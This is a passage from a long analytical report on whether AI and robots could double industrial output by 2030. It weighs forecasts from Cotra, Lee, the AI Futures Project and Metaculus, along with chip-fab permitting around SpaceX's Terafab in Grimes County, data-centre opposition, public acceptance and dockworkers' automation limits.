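| As much as industry can use | None | 2.4 | August 2028 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | March 2027 |
| 50% | Six months | 4.3 | September 2026 |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 | September 2025 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | March 2025 |

Binder thinks the average delay might be about four to six months. With heavy reinvestment, the first doubling would then take about four years. Full automation would therefore have to begin at the end of 2026, and factories are far from ready for that.

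### What has to be ready at the start

The model's timeline starts when machines can do every job in the supply chain, not when someone announces AGI. In the model, very few robots are needed at first, and building 20 million takes about four years. If AI that can do all remote work arrived at the end of 2027, engineers would have about seven months to get robots mining ore, winding transformers and repairing pumps.

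An economy that had prepared could start later. If governments and AI companies had already paid for extra turbine, transformer and machine-tool factories, and this saved a year, the latest start would be August 2029 in the fastest case and September 2027 in the 4.3-year case. So far the preparation is modest. GE Vernova, for example, aims to raise its turbine output by only half between 2026 and 2030.

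Less demanding milestones leave more time. A Chinese company that can build a factory in nine months could start on a plant run by a few people as late as spring 2030, while a Western company that needs two years would have to start by the end of 2028. The owner of a robot factory designed to run without production workers might want a year of trial running before sending people home. Construction would then have to start by spring 2029 in China and by the end of 2027 in most Western countries.

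Builders would have to break ground on a new chip fab sooner, by mid-2027, because even at Taiwan's pace, constructing the building, installing its machines and reaching volume production take about three and a half years. Converting an existing fab is more promising. If robots took over the last routine jobs there by the end of 2029, that would leave a year to show that they work reliably. Samsung set up its fab robot team in September 2026, so it would have a little over three years to automate those jobs.

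Self-sufficient AI does not require any doubling, but it does require robots working throughout the supply chain. Cotra expects deploying them to take at most a couple of years once AI can do the work. If that takes two years, AI and robots would have to be capable of every job by the end of 2028, slightly later than the date for doubling electricity.

### Forecasts for AI

The forecasts with the earliest dates concern software. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, long used the "automated coder" as its main milestone. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

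By November the group was forecasting a harder milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning a system so capable that a company with it would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be close to AGI as defined here, though the forecast does not specify what it would cost to run.

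Their main reason was a report METR published on 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping to develop it. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

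In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records of real work inside OpenAI and Google to show that AI completes much shorter tasks there than benchmark trends suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than on benchmarks. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so his evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's. But METR used well-specified tests, and repairing a broken pump in an old plant is more like the messy work Naam describes. His evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that rapid progress on benchmarks will carry over quickly to industry.

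Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expects AGI sooner than he did before. In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away, and he now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He admits he uses some urgent language to make governments pay attention. In April he listed continuous learning among the unsolved problems, because current models don't update their underlying knowledge when they encounter something new, which a machine operator does all the time.

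In late October, the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. To qualify, the system must, among other things, assemble a detailed model car from instructions. Doing this once would not show that a robot could work in a factory for months.

Metaculus forecasters do not seem to expect yearly doubling either. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, which would double the economy in just under ten years. Only 35 people answered, and income can grow more slowly than the output of steel and machines. Still, someone could expect AGI very early and reject the industrial explosion.

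*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario that includes automated industrial production by 2030. In the darker of its two endings, robots and factories have filled the special economic zones set aside for them by early 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress had run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, counting from publication in April 2025, the events of early 2030 would happen in autumn 2031. The November estimates would bring that date forward, since they put AI's contribution to its own progress five months ahead of the scenario. But these comparisons mainly cover AI development and provide very little evidence about whether factories could keep up.

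### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years, or by about the end of 2030. She gave no probability for that date, and her view may have changed since. According to Mother Jones, she said after the METR report that some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

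Lee's median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In their conversation, Cotra asks him whether he would extrapolate if makers had a robot body as good as a human one and doubled production every year. He accepts that costs fall predictably as production grows, but he doesn't think anyone can predict when a robot will become reliable and cheap to repair, which he considers just as important. The growth in humanoid shipments in 2026 is much weaker evidence about reliability than about production, because few of the robots do industrial work.

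Lee also expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time. For most tasks, a simple machine can already do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it the box of parts. A company therefore has little reason to pay for a robot that can do the other 10%. Cotra replies that AI will become general enough to learn these remaining steps without a separate project for each one.

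They also disagree about the tiny replicating machines that Cotra thinks very capable AI might develop instead of robots. To work by 2030, this route would need both an early superintelligence and very fast laboratory work. Nobody has shown that such machines could make chips or maintain a power grid.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
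| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | A general AI system that can also assemble a model car | Median of November 2030 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by January 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Less than 10% by about 2046, median in the 2070s |

None of these forecasts gives a probability that industrial output will double by 2030. The early dates are for AI that thinks, and the forecasts that include mines and power stations give much later or much vaguer dates.

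### Multiplying the steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. It lists ten things that would all have to happen and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Requirement by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
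| AI that learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Much greater production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% |

Multiplying these together gives 0.4%. Anything that happens by 2030 will also have happened by 2043, so on these numbers the chance for 2030 can't be higher than 0.4%.

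Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave robots a 60% chance because they expected AGI to speed up progress, but robot bodies were still much worse than human ones. Their estimate for chips and power depends on how much computation AGI needs. Manufacturing enough chips would be easy if AGI needed 100,000 wafers, but nearly impossible if it needed a billion. TSMC ships about 15 million wafers a year, so these amounts equal less than three days and about 67 years of its production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that matching a human brain takes at least 100,000 times as many calculations per second as Binder assumes. This assumption lowers both their 16% estimate for running costs and their 46% estimate for chips and power.

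They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. That answer can be too low if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that robot control, robot manufacture and chip supply each have a 40% chance of being ready in time. If they were independent, all three would be ready 6.4% of the time. But suppose they depend on whether AI becomes an excellent engineer by 2028, which also has a 40% chance. If it does, each has an 80% chance of being ready, and if it doesn't, each has about 13%. Each still has a 40% chance overall, but all three are now ready 21% of the time. If two of them are ready, the chance that the third is ready rises from 40% to about 77%.

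The answer can also be too low if a step could succeed in several ways and the estimate counts only one, especially if the step looks unlikely. Getting running costs low enough is the least likely step in the table, at 16%. If a different kind of software had a 40% chance of making AI cheap enough when the expected route failed, that step would rise to about 50% and the final answer would rise from 0.4% to 1.2%. A backup with the same 40% chance would raise the robot step from 60% to 76%, but the final answer to only 0.5%.

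Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for both problems. They defined the steps broadly enough to include different routes, and they assumed that a world on track for AGI would build fabs and power plants far faster than today's. Their method is sound in principle, and the dispute is over whether their conditional estimates are high enough. Such estimates can easily stay too close to present conditions, because people find it hard to imagine how different the world would be after several unlikely events.

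Events since 2023 have raised some of the chances. Better algorithms look much more likely now that AI has helped to prove a famous conjecture. Robots can do many unfamiliar tasks, and ASML is expanding faster than it planned. It is less clear that AI learns physical skills faster than people, and GPT-6 Astra was slow and expensive to run when it controlled robots. If the chances are now, at a rough guess, 95% for algorithms, 70% for learning, 50% for running costs, and 80% each for robots and chips, the combined chance for 2043 is about 8%. The five ways in which progress could be derailed matter most here, because together they limit the chance to 38% even if everything else succeeds. OpenAI postponed a model over safety, which suggests that such delays are a real possibility.

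A 2030 deadline leaves less time for wars and depressions to interfere, but it also gives robot makers and chipmakers only four years instead of seventeen. The argument applies mainly to self-sufficient AI, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked about nearly all human work. A plant run by a few people requires only two or three of the steps, and industry could double while people still did some of the jobs.

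### How long adoption takes

Companies may take years to start using machines that can already do a job. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this about AI in general in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, and they expect the whole process to take decades. They give the example of factory owners who gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity.

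If robots follow that pattern, the 2030 deadline cannot be met. But human engineers and managers had to work out how to use electric motors, whereas AGI could redesign the factory and explain the new layout to everyone who worked there. This would remove much of the delay, but it would still take time to test the new line, replace equipment that still works, and persuade cautious owners that the robots are safe.

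Lee's examples suggest that these remaining delays can be long. Starship's delivery robots have worked for years without spreading everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis work too, but Lee expects it will take the company years to build enough cars and get approval in enough places for most taxis to be driverless. Both companies operate among the public on city streets, though, and a robot inside a chip plant would avoid many of the problems that causes.

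Cotra's estimate of a couple of years relies on this difference, since the AI industry sells mostly to other businesses, faces little regulation and readily adopts new technology. She adds that if the necessary abilities take several more years to develop, companies will already have installed earlier AI systems throughout the supply chain and could quickly replace them with better ones. This is convincing for a fab whose scheduling already runs on AI, but less so for a power station where people still do the repairs, because new software would have no robot to control.

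Evidence from 2026 supports her view of AI companies and Lee's view of factories. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff estimated in one survey that AI sped up programmers' work by 1.25 times, and in another about seven months later by four times. Employees probably overestimate the speed-up. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR considered that too low. But programmers have clearly taken up the tools quickly, while factories and warehouses still buy few humanoid robots, many of them for trials.

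Cotra's couple of years would have to cover both kinds of workplace. If AI and robots could do every job by the end of 2027, a two-year delay would leave a year to spare. Any delay of more than three years would miss the end-of-2030 deadline, even with that very early start and before counting opposition to permits or new laws.

### What to look for by 2028

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on which signs to watch. Both want to know how many robots companies make and how capable those robots are, and Lee pays particular attention to what they cost to buy and repair. The table adds signs from chipmaking and electricity, which an industrial doubling would also need.

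| What to watch | Would favour fast automation | Would favour slow automation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Robots work for months in ordinary factories without remote helpers | Customers still keep staff ready to take over |
| Robot sales | Factories buy hundreds of thousands of humanoids a year | Most humanoids still go to entertainment and research |
| Repairs | Robots last for years and are cheap to fix | Joints and hands often go back to the manufacturer |
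| Fab maintenance | Robots open, clean and restart many kinds of machine | Robots do a few standard procedures |
| EUV machines | ASML makes more than 200 a year | ASML makes about 110 a year, as it now plans |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova's output is far above its 2028 target of 24 GW a year | Output is close to the target |
| People the AI industry depends on | The number falls well below Cotra's guess of tens of millions | The number hardly changes |

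Sales figures don't show whether robot hands are held back by price or by technology. Cotra would like to know whether $100 million could buy one excellent hand. If it could, the main obstacle would be price, which usually falls as production grows. Otherwise, engineers would still have to invent such a hand, and forecasts based on falling costs would be too optimistic. She would also move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

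Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoids rose very quickly, even if the robots were mediocre. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if companies redesigned their equipment, for example with bigger knobs. But the robots would have to be doing useful work, because manufacturers could make a million humanoids for theme parks without the robots being able to replace a repair crew.

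Fixed arms and self-driving vehicles could plausibly spread rapidly through mines, fabs and warehouses by 2028 while humanoids remain rare. Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficient AI, because the supply chain would need fewer people. Lee would see companies automating the easy 95–99% of each job and keeping a person for the rest. The test of who was right would be whether plants that had already cut their staff from a hundred to five still needed those five.

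## Local permission for land, water and power

A new American chip fab would have to break ground by about mid-2027 to reach volume production by the end of 2030. Before construction starts, its owner usually needs agreement from a county or city, a state environmental agency and an electricity supplier, and often from school boards and federal agencies too. Officials who want the plant can grant most of these approvals within a few months, but they can take years if residents organise against it or state officials change their minds.

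### What a plant needs, and from whom

The table lists the consents roughly in the order in which a developer seeks them.

| Consent | Who decides | How long it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | City or county | Several months if the land needs rezoning | Officials refuse, or neighbours sue |
| Tax agreement | County, school boards and state | About three months for Terafab | Officials vote against it |
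| Federal environmental review | Any federal agency that supplies money, land or a permit | Up to two years by law for a full review | A court tells the agency to redo it |
| Air permit | Usually the state | Up to a year by law for a large source of pollution | The state refuses or suspends permits |
| Water and wetlands | State agencies, water suppliers and the Army Corps of Engineers | Months to more than a year | Supplies are too small, or the damage too great |
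| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | Months to several years | The grid lacks capacity |
| Building and fire permits | City or county | Weeks or months, often in stages | The plans break safety rules |

Developers apply for several of these at once, so adding up the times would exaggerate the wait. The air permit can be especially important because federal law forbids building a large new source of pollution until the regulator issues one. Full federal reviews have been slower, averaging four and a half years for those that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. Congress set the two-year limit only in 2023. But a company that builds on private land with its own money may not need a federal review.

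Texas counties have almost no zoning powers, so Grimes County could not simply have barred SpaceX and Tesla from building Terafab, their chip complex, on land they owned, but it could refuse them a tax break. KXXV's *Grimes County Commissioners approve reinvestment zone and tax break for SpaceX project* quotes Michele Gremillion, a resident who had opposed all such breaks until she learned that tax breaks were the county's only way to influence a private project.

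### Terafab in Grimes County

Grimes County's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026), published in May, described a "reinvestment zone" around the Gibbons Creek Reservoir, within which the county can offer tax breaks. The notice put the cost of Terafab's initial phases at $55 billion. County commissioners appointed a committee to review the tax break, then held the hearing and voted on the same day, 3 June.

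Most speakers opposed it. They feared for water and power supplies, wildlife and the county's dark night skies, according to a Reuters report carried by Zawya, *SpaceX wins Texas tax breaks for chip project, ahead of record IPO*. Many asked for a delay because they knew so little about the plans. At an earlier meeting, described in KXXV's *Grimes County commissioners hear public comment on SpaceX Terefab*, one resident wanted training and equipment for the volunteer fire departments, which could not handle an industrial emergency. Supporters talked about jobs and competition with China.

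The commissioners approved the zone and the tax break four to one. David Tullos, who voted against both, said the process had felt "more like a capitulation" than a negotiation, according to KEDT's *Grimes County leaders approve tax break for planned SpaceX chip facility* (2026). SpaceX agreed to invest at least $5 billion and create at least 1,800 jobs. It pays $10 million at the start and $20 million a year for 35 years, or $710 million in total, instead of county property tax.

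Tullos called this a 100% tax abatement, while a SpaceX lawyer later put it at about 78%. Both could be right if SpaceX pays no property tax but makes a fixed payment equal to about 22% of what it would have owed. The full property tax would then be about $91 million a year, of which the county would give up about $71 million.

Even so, $20 million is a large sum for a county of 34,000 people that had budgeted for $38 million of revenue in 2026. Musk said the deal would raise the county's tax revenue by about 25%. The payment is more than 50% of the budgeted revenue, so he may have been counting other local taxes as well. The payment seems to be fixed in dollars. If prices rose by 3% a year, the last payment would buy only what $7 million buys today.

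The county also used the agreement to further its side in an unrelated dispute over a proposed high-speed rail line. According to Texas Rail Advocates (2026), a group that promotes railways, one clause states that SpaceX does not intend to support the line.

A county that attaches conditions to a tax rebate can withhold the money, but it has less power over construction. In 2020 Travis County promised Tesla a partial tax rebate for its Austin factory if, among other things, half the workers lived in the county. The factory has since opened, but KUT's *Tesla stands to lose millions in tax rebates* (2025) reports that the county had paid nothing by November 2025 because Tesla had not supplied enough proof that it was complying.

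In a separate decision on school taxes on 14 July, two local school boards approved eight agreements that limit how much of Terafab's value they can tax. The consultancy Strategic Partnerships says the agreements are worth an estimated $1.66 billion to the company. One of the boards also asked SpaceX for more information, according to KXXV's *Two Grimes County school boards approve crucial tax break*. The state added a $30 million grant, which the Office of the Texas Governor announced in *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026).

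### Water, gas and politics

Residents got their first direct answers from SpaceX in August, more than two months after the county's vote. Its representatives said the reservoir's storage capacity was a major reason for choosing the site, according to KXXV's *SpaceX Terafab representatives answer questions at Grimes County Commissioners Court*. They promised the plant would recycle water and not deplete local supplies or dry up the Navasota River.

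They also promised that Terafab would not raise other customers' electricity bills, because SpaceX would build its own gas-fired power stations. Generating its own power could spare the company a long wait for a grid connection. But the stations would need air permits from the state, and the turbines can take years to arrive.

Some people live on land that SpaceX may want. SpaceX's *Project Description*, part of its application for the school-tax limits, lists 62 properties with structures such as houses and barns on about 7,200 acres. It says the company would probably demolish the structures on any land it acquired. SpaceX's lawyer told the June hearing that nobody would have to sell their home. The company could afford to offer owners high prices, since ten times the properties' assessed value of $25 million would be 1.5% of the first phase's $16.8 billion cost.

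The tax breaks became an issue in the election for governor. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate, accused the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, of granting the school-tax break in exchange for a $500,000 campaign donation from Musk, according to Jalopnik. In October she sued for uncensored copies of messages between Abbott's office and Musk's companies. The office had earlier released 1,374 pages, most of them redacted. Abbott called the lawsuit "another act of desperation". FOX 7 Austin's *Gina Hinojosa sues Gov. Greg Abbott over communications with Elon Musk* notes that the donations and incentives do not by themselves prove improper conduct.

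Hinojosa won the election and takes office in January 2027. She has promised a moratorium on data centres, which may not cover a chip fab. The school-tax agreements would be hard for her to undo, because Abbott, the school districts and SpaceX had signed them by August.

Graves (2026), in *Citizens group sues Grimes County for public records tied to SpaceX TeraFab*, reported that a residents' group sued the county in early November. The suit is about access to documents, so winning it would not in itself stop construction. SpaceX has also applied to run a concrete plant near the reservoir. KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* says that the official construction period began on December 1 and that the county was still reviewing building plans that month. Crews had been laying foundations since at least mid-September, about four months after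 the hearing notice appeared.

### The same steps in Taiwan and China

Taiwan builds most of its leading fabs in science parks. A government bureau runs each park, prepares the land, arranges water and power, and seeks environmental approval for the whole site. A chipmaker that moves in can therefore skip many of the separate negotiations an American developer faces. But the park still needs local consent. In 2023 TSMC gave up plans for a fab at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, after residents protested against losing their land to a park expansion. It found space elsewhere in Taiwan.

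Chinese city governments control the supply of industrial land and compete for factories. Tesla signed its agreement with Shanghai in July 2018, obtained the land in October and broke ground in January 2019, about six months after signing. Terafab's four months look faster, though SpaceX had probably been talking to officials before the notice appeared. A rural American county that wants a factory can evidently move as fast as Shanghai, but other American sites have been far slower. Micron announced a group of memory fabs in Clay, New York, in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026, after a long environmental review.

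### Opposition to data centres

Data centres need the same kinds of consent as factories, and developers have proposed so many that opponents are now experienced at fighting them. In August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to audit data centre projects, which in effect suspended new grid connections for them. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop approving data centre projects until the audit was finished. He had previously welcomed the industry, and a few months earlier a developer could reasonably have considered Texas one of the safest places to build.

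The pause on environmental permits lasted about two months. The agency resumed reviews on 16 November, and within days news emerged that it had given SpaceX an air permit for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, the company's base in South Texas. ERCOT had not yet published its findings, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Public Citizen, a campaign group, complained in *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) that the agency had restarted without telling the public. The pause did not stop work on Terafab, which is a chip plant.

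Developers who generate their own power can avoid only part of such a pause. Chevron plans to supply Microsoft with 2.67 GW from a gas plant in West Texas that will not connect to ERCOT's grid, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*. Such a plant doesn't need ERCOT's approval, but it does need an air permit, and Abbott's September order covered air permits too.

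Opponents can also go to court. xAI, Musk's AI company, powers its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company over pollution from the turbines. The lawsuit had apparently not shut them down by October, when Jalopnik described them as still powering the data centre. A developer that builds before legal disputes are settled may gain months, but it risks having to switch off equipment it has already paid for.

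Estimates of the value of blocked and delayed projects are large but rough. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local opposition, estimates that by March 2025 opponents had blocked $18 billion of American data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion. It counted a further $98 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. It used public sources and added up the projects' announced costs, so a $10 billion project delayed by a few months counts as much as one delayed by years.

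Many announced projects would never have gone ahead even without local opposition. Large customers waiting to connect to ERCOT's grid in Texas have requested 474 GW, more than five times its record demand, and the head of the state's utility commission says much of that demand may never appear. Totals of blocked investment are therefore good evidence that opposition is widespread, but they don't reliably measure how much computing capacity it has prevented.

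### Attempts to speed things up

To shorten approval, Congress in 2024 exempted some subsidised chip plants from federal environmental review, including those that began construction by the end of that year. This mostly removed the risk that a review would interrupt projects already under way, so the delay it avoided is very hard to measure. The exemption does not cover air permits or local consent.

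A developer can avoid local zoning by building on federal land. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make sites available for data centres, and the Department of Energy chose four, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. But using federal land usually requires a decision by a federal agency, which can trigger an environmental review, so the order also told agencies to look for exemptions from these reviews. Without an exemption, a company might spend up to two years on the review.

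Texas, by contrast, has tightened its requirements for connecting to the grid. A state law, Senate Bill 6, requires large electricity customers to show that they control a site, pay most of the cost of grid upgrades and accept being cut off in emergencies. These rules may slow individual projects, but they could speed up the queue as a whole by driving out developers who have reserved a place without a serious plan.

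### What consent adds to a schedule

The next table estimates how early a company would have to apply to break ground on a fab in mid-2027, assuming no construction starts before approval.

| Wait before construction | Time | Latest application |
|---|---|---|
| As short as Terafab's | 4 months | Early 2027 |
| Air permit that takes the full year | 12 months | Mid-2026 |
| Full federal review at the legal limit | 24 months | Mid-2025 |
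| As long as Micron's in New York | 39 months | Spring 2024 |

A company that started looking for a new site in December 2026 would therefore need almost everything to go as smoothly as it did in Grimes County to open a fab by 2030. The Micron figure covers the time from announcement to ground-breaking, so it includes time spent on business decisions as well as permits. Chipmakers that already hold approved land, such as Texas Instruments at Sherman, have a much better chance of opening another fab by 2030.

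Some permits also delay work after ground-breaking. In a 2021 study of fab construction, John VerWey of Georgetown University found that American fabs took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s. Regulation probably doesn't explain all of this increase of about eight months, because fabs also became larger and more complicated.

Ordinary factories have more time, but a year's wait for permission would lengthen their schedules proportionally more. A robot factory that takes two years to build would take three. Assembling robots causes little pollution, so the factory itself might not need a major air permit, but the steelworks, chemical plants and gas-fired power stations that supplied it probably would.

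Waiting for permits would slow an industrial explosion less than an equally long construction delay, because a company waiting for a permit has usually committed only land, fees and planning, not steel and machines. It could also apply for many sites in advance if it knew what it wanted to build.

The number of applications for land, water and power would grow with the economy. If the economy doubled three times, it would need new plants with seven times the capacity of all the existing ones. AI could write the applications and help officials check them, but it could not make residents of a county with one Terafab welcome several more.

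### Whether builders can just move next door

SpaceX's data centre at Starbase illustrates, at a local level, Binder's point that if one place refuses automated industry, another will accept it. The company asked the neighbouring city of Brownsville to remove 444 acres from its territory, saying this would let it build "quicker and more economically". Brownsville agreed in August 2026, in return for up to $220 million towards water infrastructure, according to Common Dreams' *World's Richest Person Elon Musk Seeks Corporate Welfare for Texas Data Center*. In November the city imposed a 90-day moratorium on data centre permits, but this did not apply to SpaceX's land, which was no longer part of the city.

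A week later, Garcia (2026) reported in *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* that Starbase had scheduled a hearing on a possible tax break for the project. SpaceX employees founded that city, and two of its three commissioners work for the company, according to KSAT's *SpaceX wants a tax break meant to create jobs in low-income areas* (2026). Few companies have such a friendly city government nearby, but many could afford a payment like the one to Brownsville, which was less than 1% of the project's cost.

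SpaceX also said in its application for the school-tax limits that it had compared sites in Texas, Arizona, New Mexico and Nevada, partly on permitting speed, and that without the limits it would probably take Terafab out of Texas. This is weak evidence that it would have left, because applicants have to state that the tax limit was a compelling factor in their decision, and SpaceX had a billion dollars at stake. The reservoir, which helped attract it to Grimes County, would also have been hard to replace in a desert state.

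Moving a short distance doesn't help when a state or federal authority objects. Brownsville's moratorium could not affect the Starbase data centre, but the state's pause on permits could. xAI's turbines are in a different state from its data centre, but federal air pollution law applies in both states. If Hinojosa imposes her moratorium, data centre developers will have to wait or leave Texas.

Refusals by single counties are therefore unlikely to stop automated industry in a country as large as the United States, especially factories that need little water. But a refusal can use up the time a particular project has left. A chipmaker that lost a vote in March 2027 would have about three months to find another site, get local approval and break ground. Terafab took longer than that even with a county that approved its project.

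## What workers and the public would have to accept

Local officials can approve a plant within months, but workers also have to be willing to work with its robots, and voters have to keep tolerating the results. This acceptance is harder to observe than a permit because no document records it. Workers usually withdraw it by striking, and voters by electing someone who promises restrictions.

### From mining to AI

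In 1996, waste from a Philippine mine partly owned by the Canadian mining company Placer Dome spilled into a river. The next year Jim Cooney, an executive at the company, began to speak of a "social licence to operate", meaning the acceptance a mine needs from its neighbours on top of its legal permits. No authority issues this licence, so companies often learn they have lost it only when people block the road.

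Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has applied a similar idea to AI. In June 2025 he told start-up founders that anyone who used energy had "better have social permission to use it", according to Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella says AI must prove its massive energy consumption is worth* (2025). He said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the industry would quickly lose permission to use scarce energy for AI unless AI improved health, education, public services and business competitiveness across the economy, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026).

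Nadella later extended the idea from electricity to jobs. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal there is "no societal permission for an AI future that hollows out entire industries". He was criticising OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models compete with the cheaper ones Microsoft now sells, so the warning also suits his business. He has not explained who grants this permission or how they could refuse it.

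The newsletter Gradient Flow argues that the public is hostile to AI companies because it has not consented to what they are doing, and that the companies mistake this for a communications problem. People may accept that AI is useful and still object to a few executives imposing it on them. A larger payment can then increase their hostility, because it looks like an attempt to buy their agreement.

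### Four things to accept

Most industrial robots work behind fences or stop when a person enters their area. Robots that carried boxes, fitted parts and repaired machines in existing factories would have to share the floor with people. Those people would need to trust the heavy robots not to hit them or fall on them.

People would also have to accept the loss of industrial jobs. Manufacturers employ nearly 13 million workers in the United States alone. Binder expects factories to hire more people at the start of the boom, so many of those who later lost their jobs might have held them for only a few years.

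Until robots were ready, AI would direct human workers through cameras and earpieces. Milder versions are already common. Warehouse workers collect goods on instructions from a computer voice, and apps direct delivery drivers to their next stop. In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Timothy Lee agreed that an AI could one day run a whole society this way, but he doubted that people would let AI make all the major decisions, and hoped they wouldn't. An apprentice electrician might still welcome advice from an earpiece, especially if it raised her pay and she could ignore it. European Union law already limits automated management in app-based work, where a human must make any decision to dismiss someone.

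Finally, a large share of output would go into new factories instead of consumption. Suppose an automated economy makes 100 units of goods a year after replacing its worn-out equipment, and each unit it invests in new factories adds 0.8 units to the next year's output. It grows by 16% a year if it invests 20% of that output, and by 40% if it invests 50%.

| Year | Goods left for people if 20% goes into factories | Goods left for people if 50% goes into factories |
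|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 |
| 2 | 93 | 70 |
| 3 | 108 | 98 |
| 4 | 125 | 137 |
| 5 | 145 | 192 |

With the higher share, people have less to consume for the first three years and more from the fourth. By the end of year four, when many governments would already have faced an election, people have still received about 12% less in total. They catch up only around the end of year five.

Companies would largely determine the share by reinvesting their profits, without a public vote. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Most people would notice only that houses and cars had become more expensive. In Binder's model, consumption never falls below today's level, but people would have to wait for most of the benefit.

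### Dockworkers who kept control of the cranes

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts have some of the strongest protections against automation of any industrial workers. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), closed the ports for three days in October 2024. In February 2025, nearly 99% of voting members approved a contract that runs until 30 September 2030, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). The contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports (FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*) and raises pay by 62% over six years.

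The full text, published by the employers' group USMX, bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. It also bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". Employers may introduce other new technology only after agreeing with the union on how many people will work with it.

If the union and the employer can't agree, the union can delay the technology but not veto it. Local negotiators have 120 days, after which a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If it fails, the dispute must go to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearings. An employer could get a binding decision in about seven months, plus the time the hearings take.

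New yard cranes that stack containers may be operated remotely, but each must have its own crane operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. A company that breaks the technology rules at its terminal pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a large company might consider affordable. The union can also stop work if the company refuses to acknowledge a violation, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

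The union has also long shared in the gains from technology. Since 1960, shippers have paid a royalty on container cargo because containers need far fewer dockworkers than loose cargo. The contract keeps this royalty and a later one at $1 a ton each to supplement wages. Another $1 a ton pays for healthcare.

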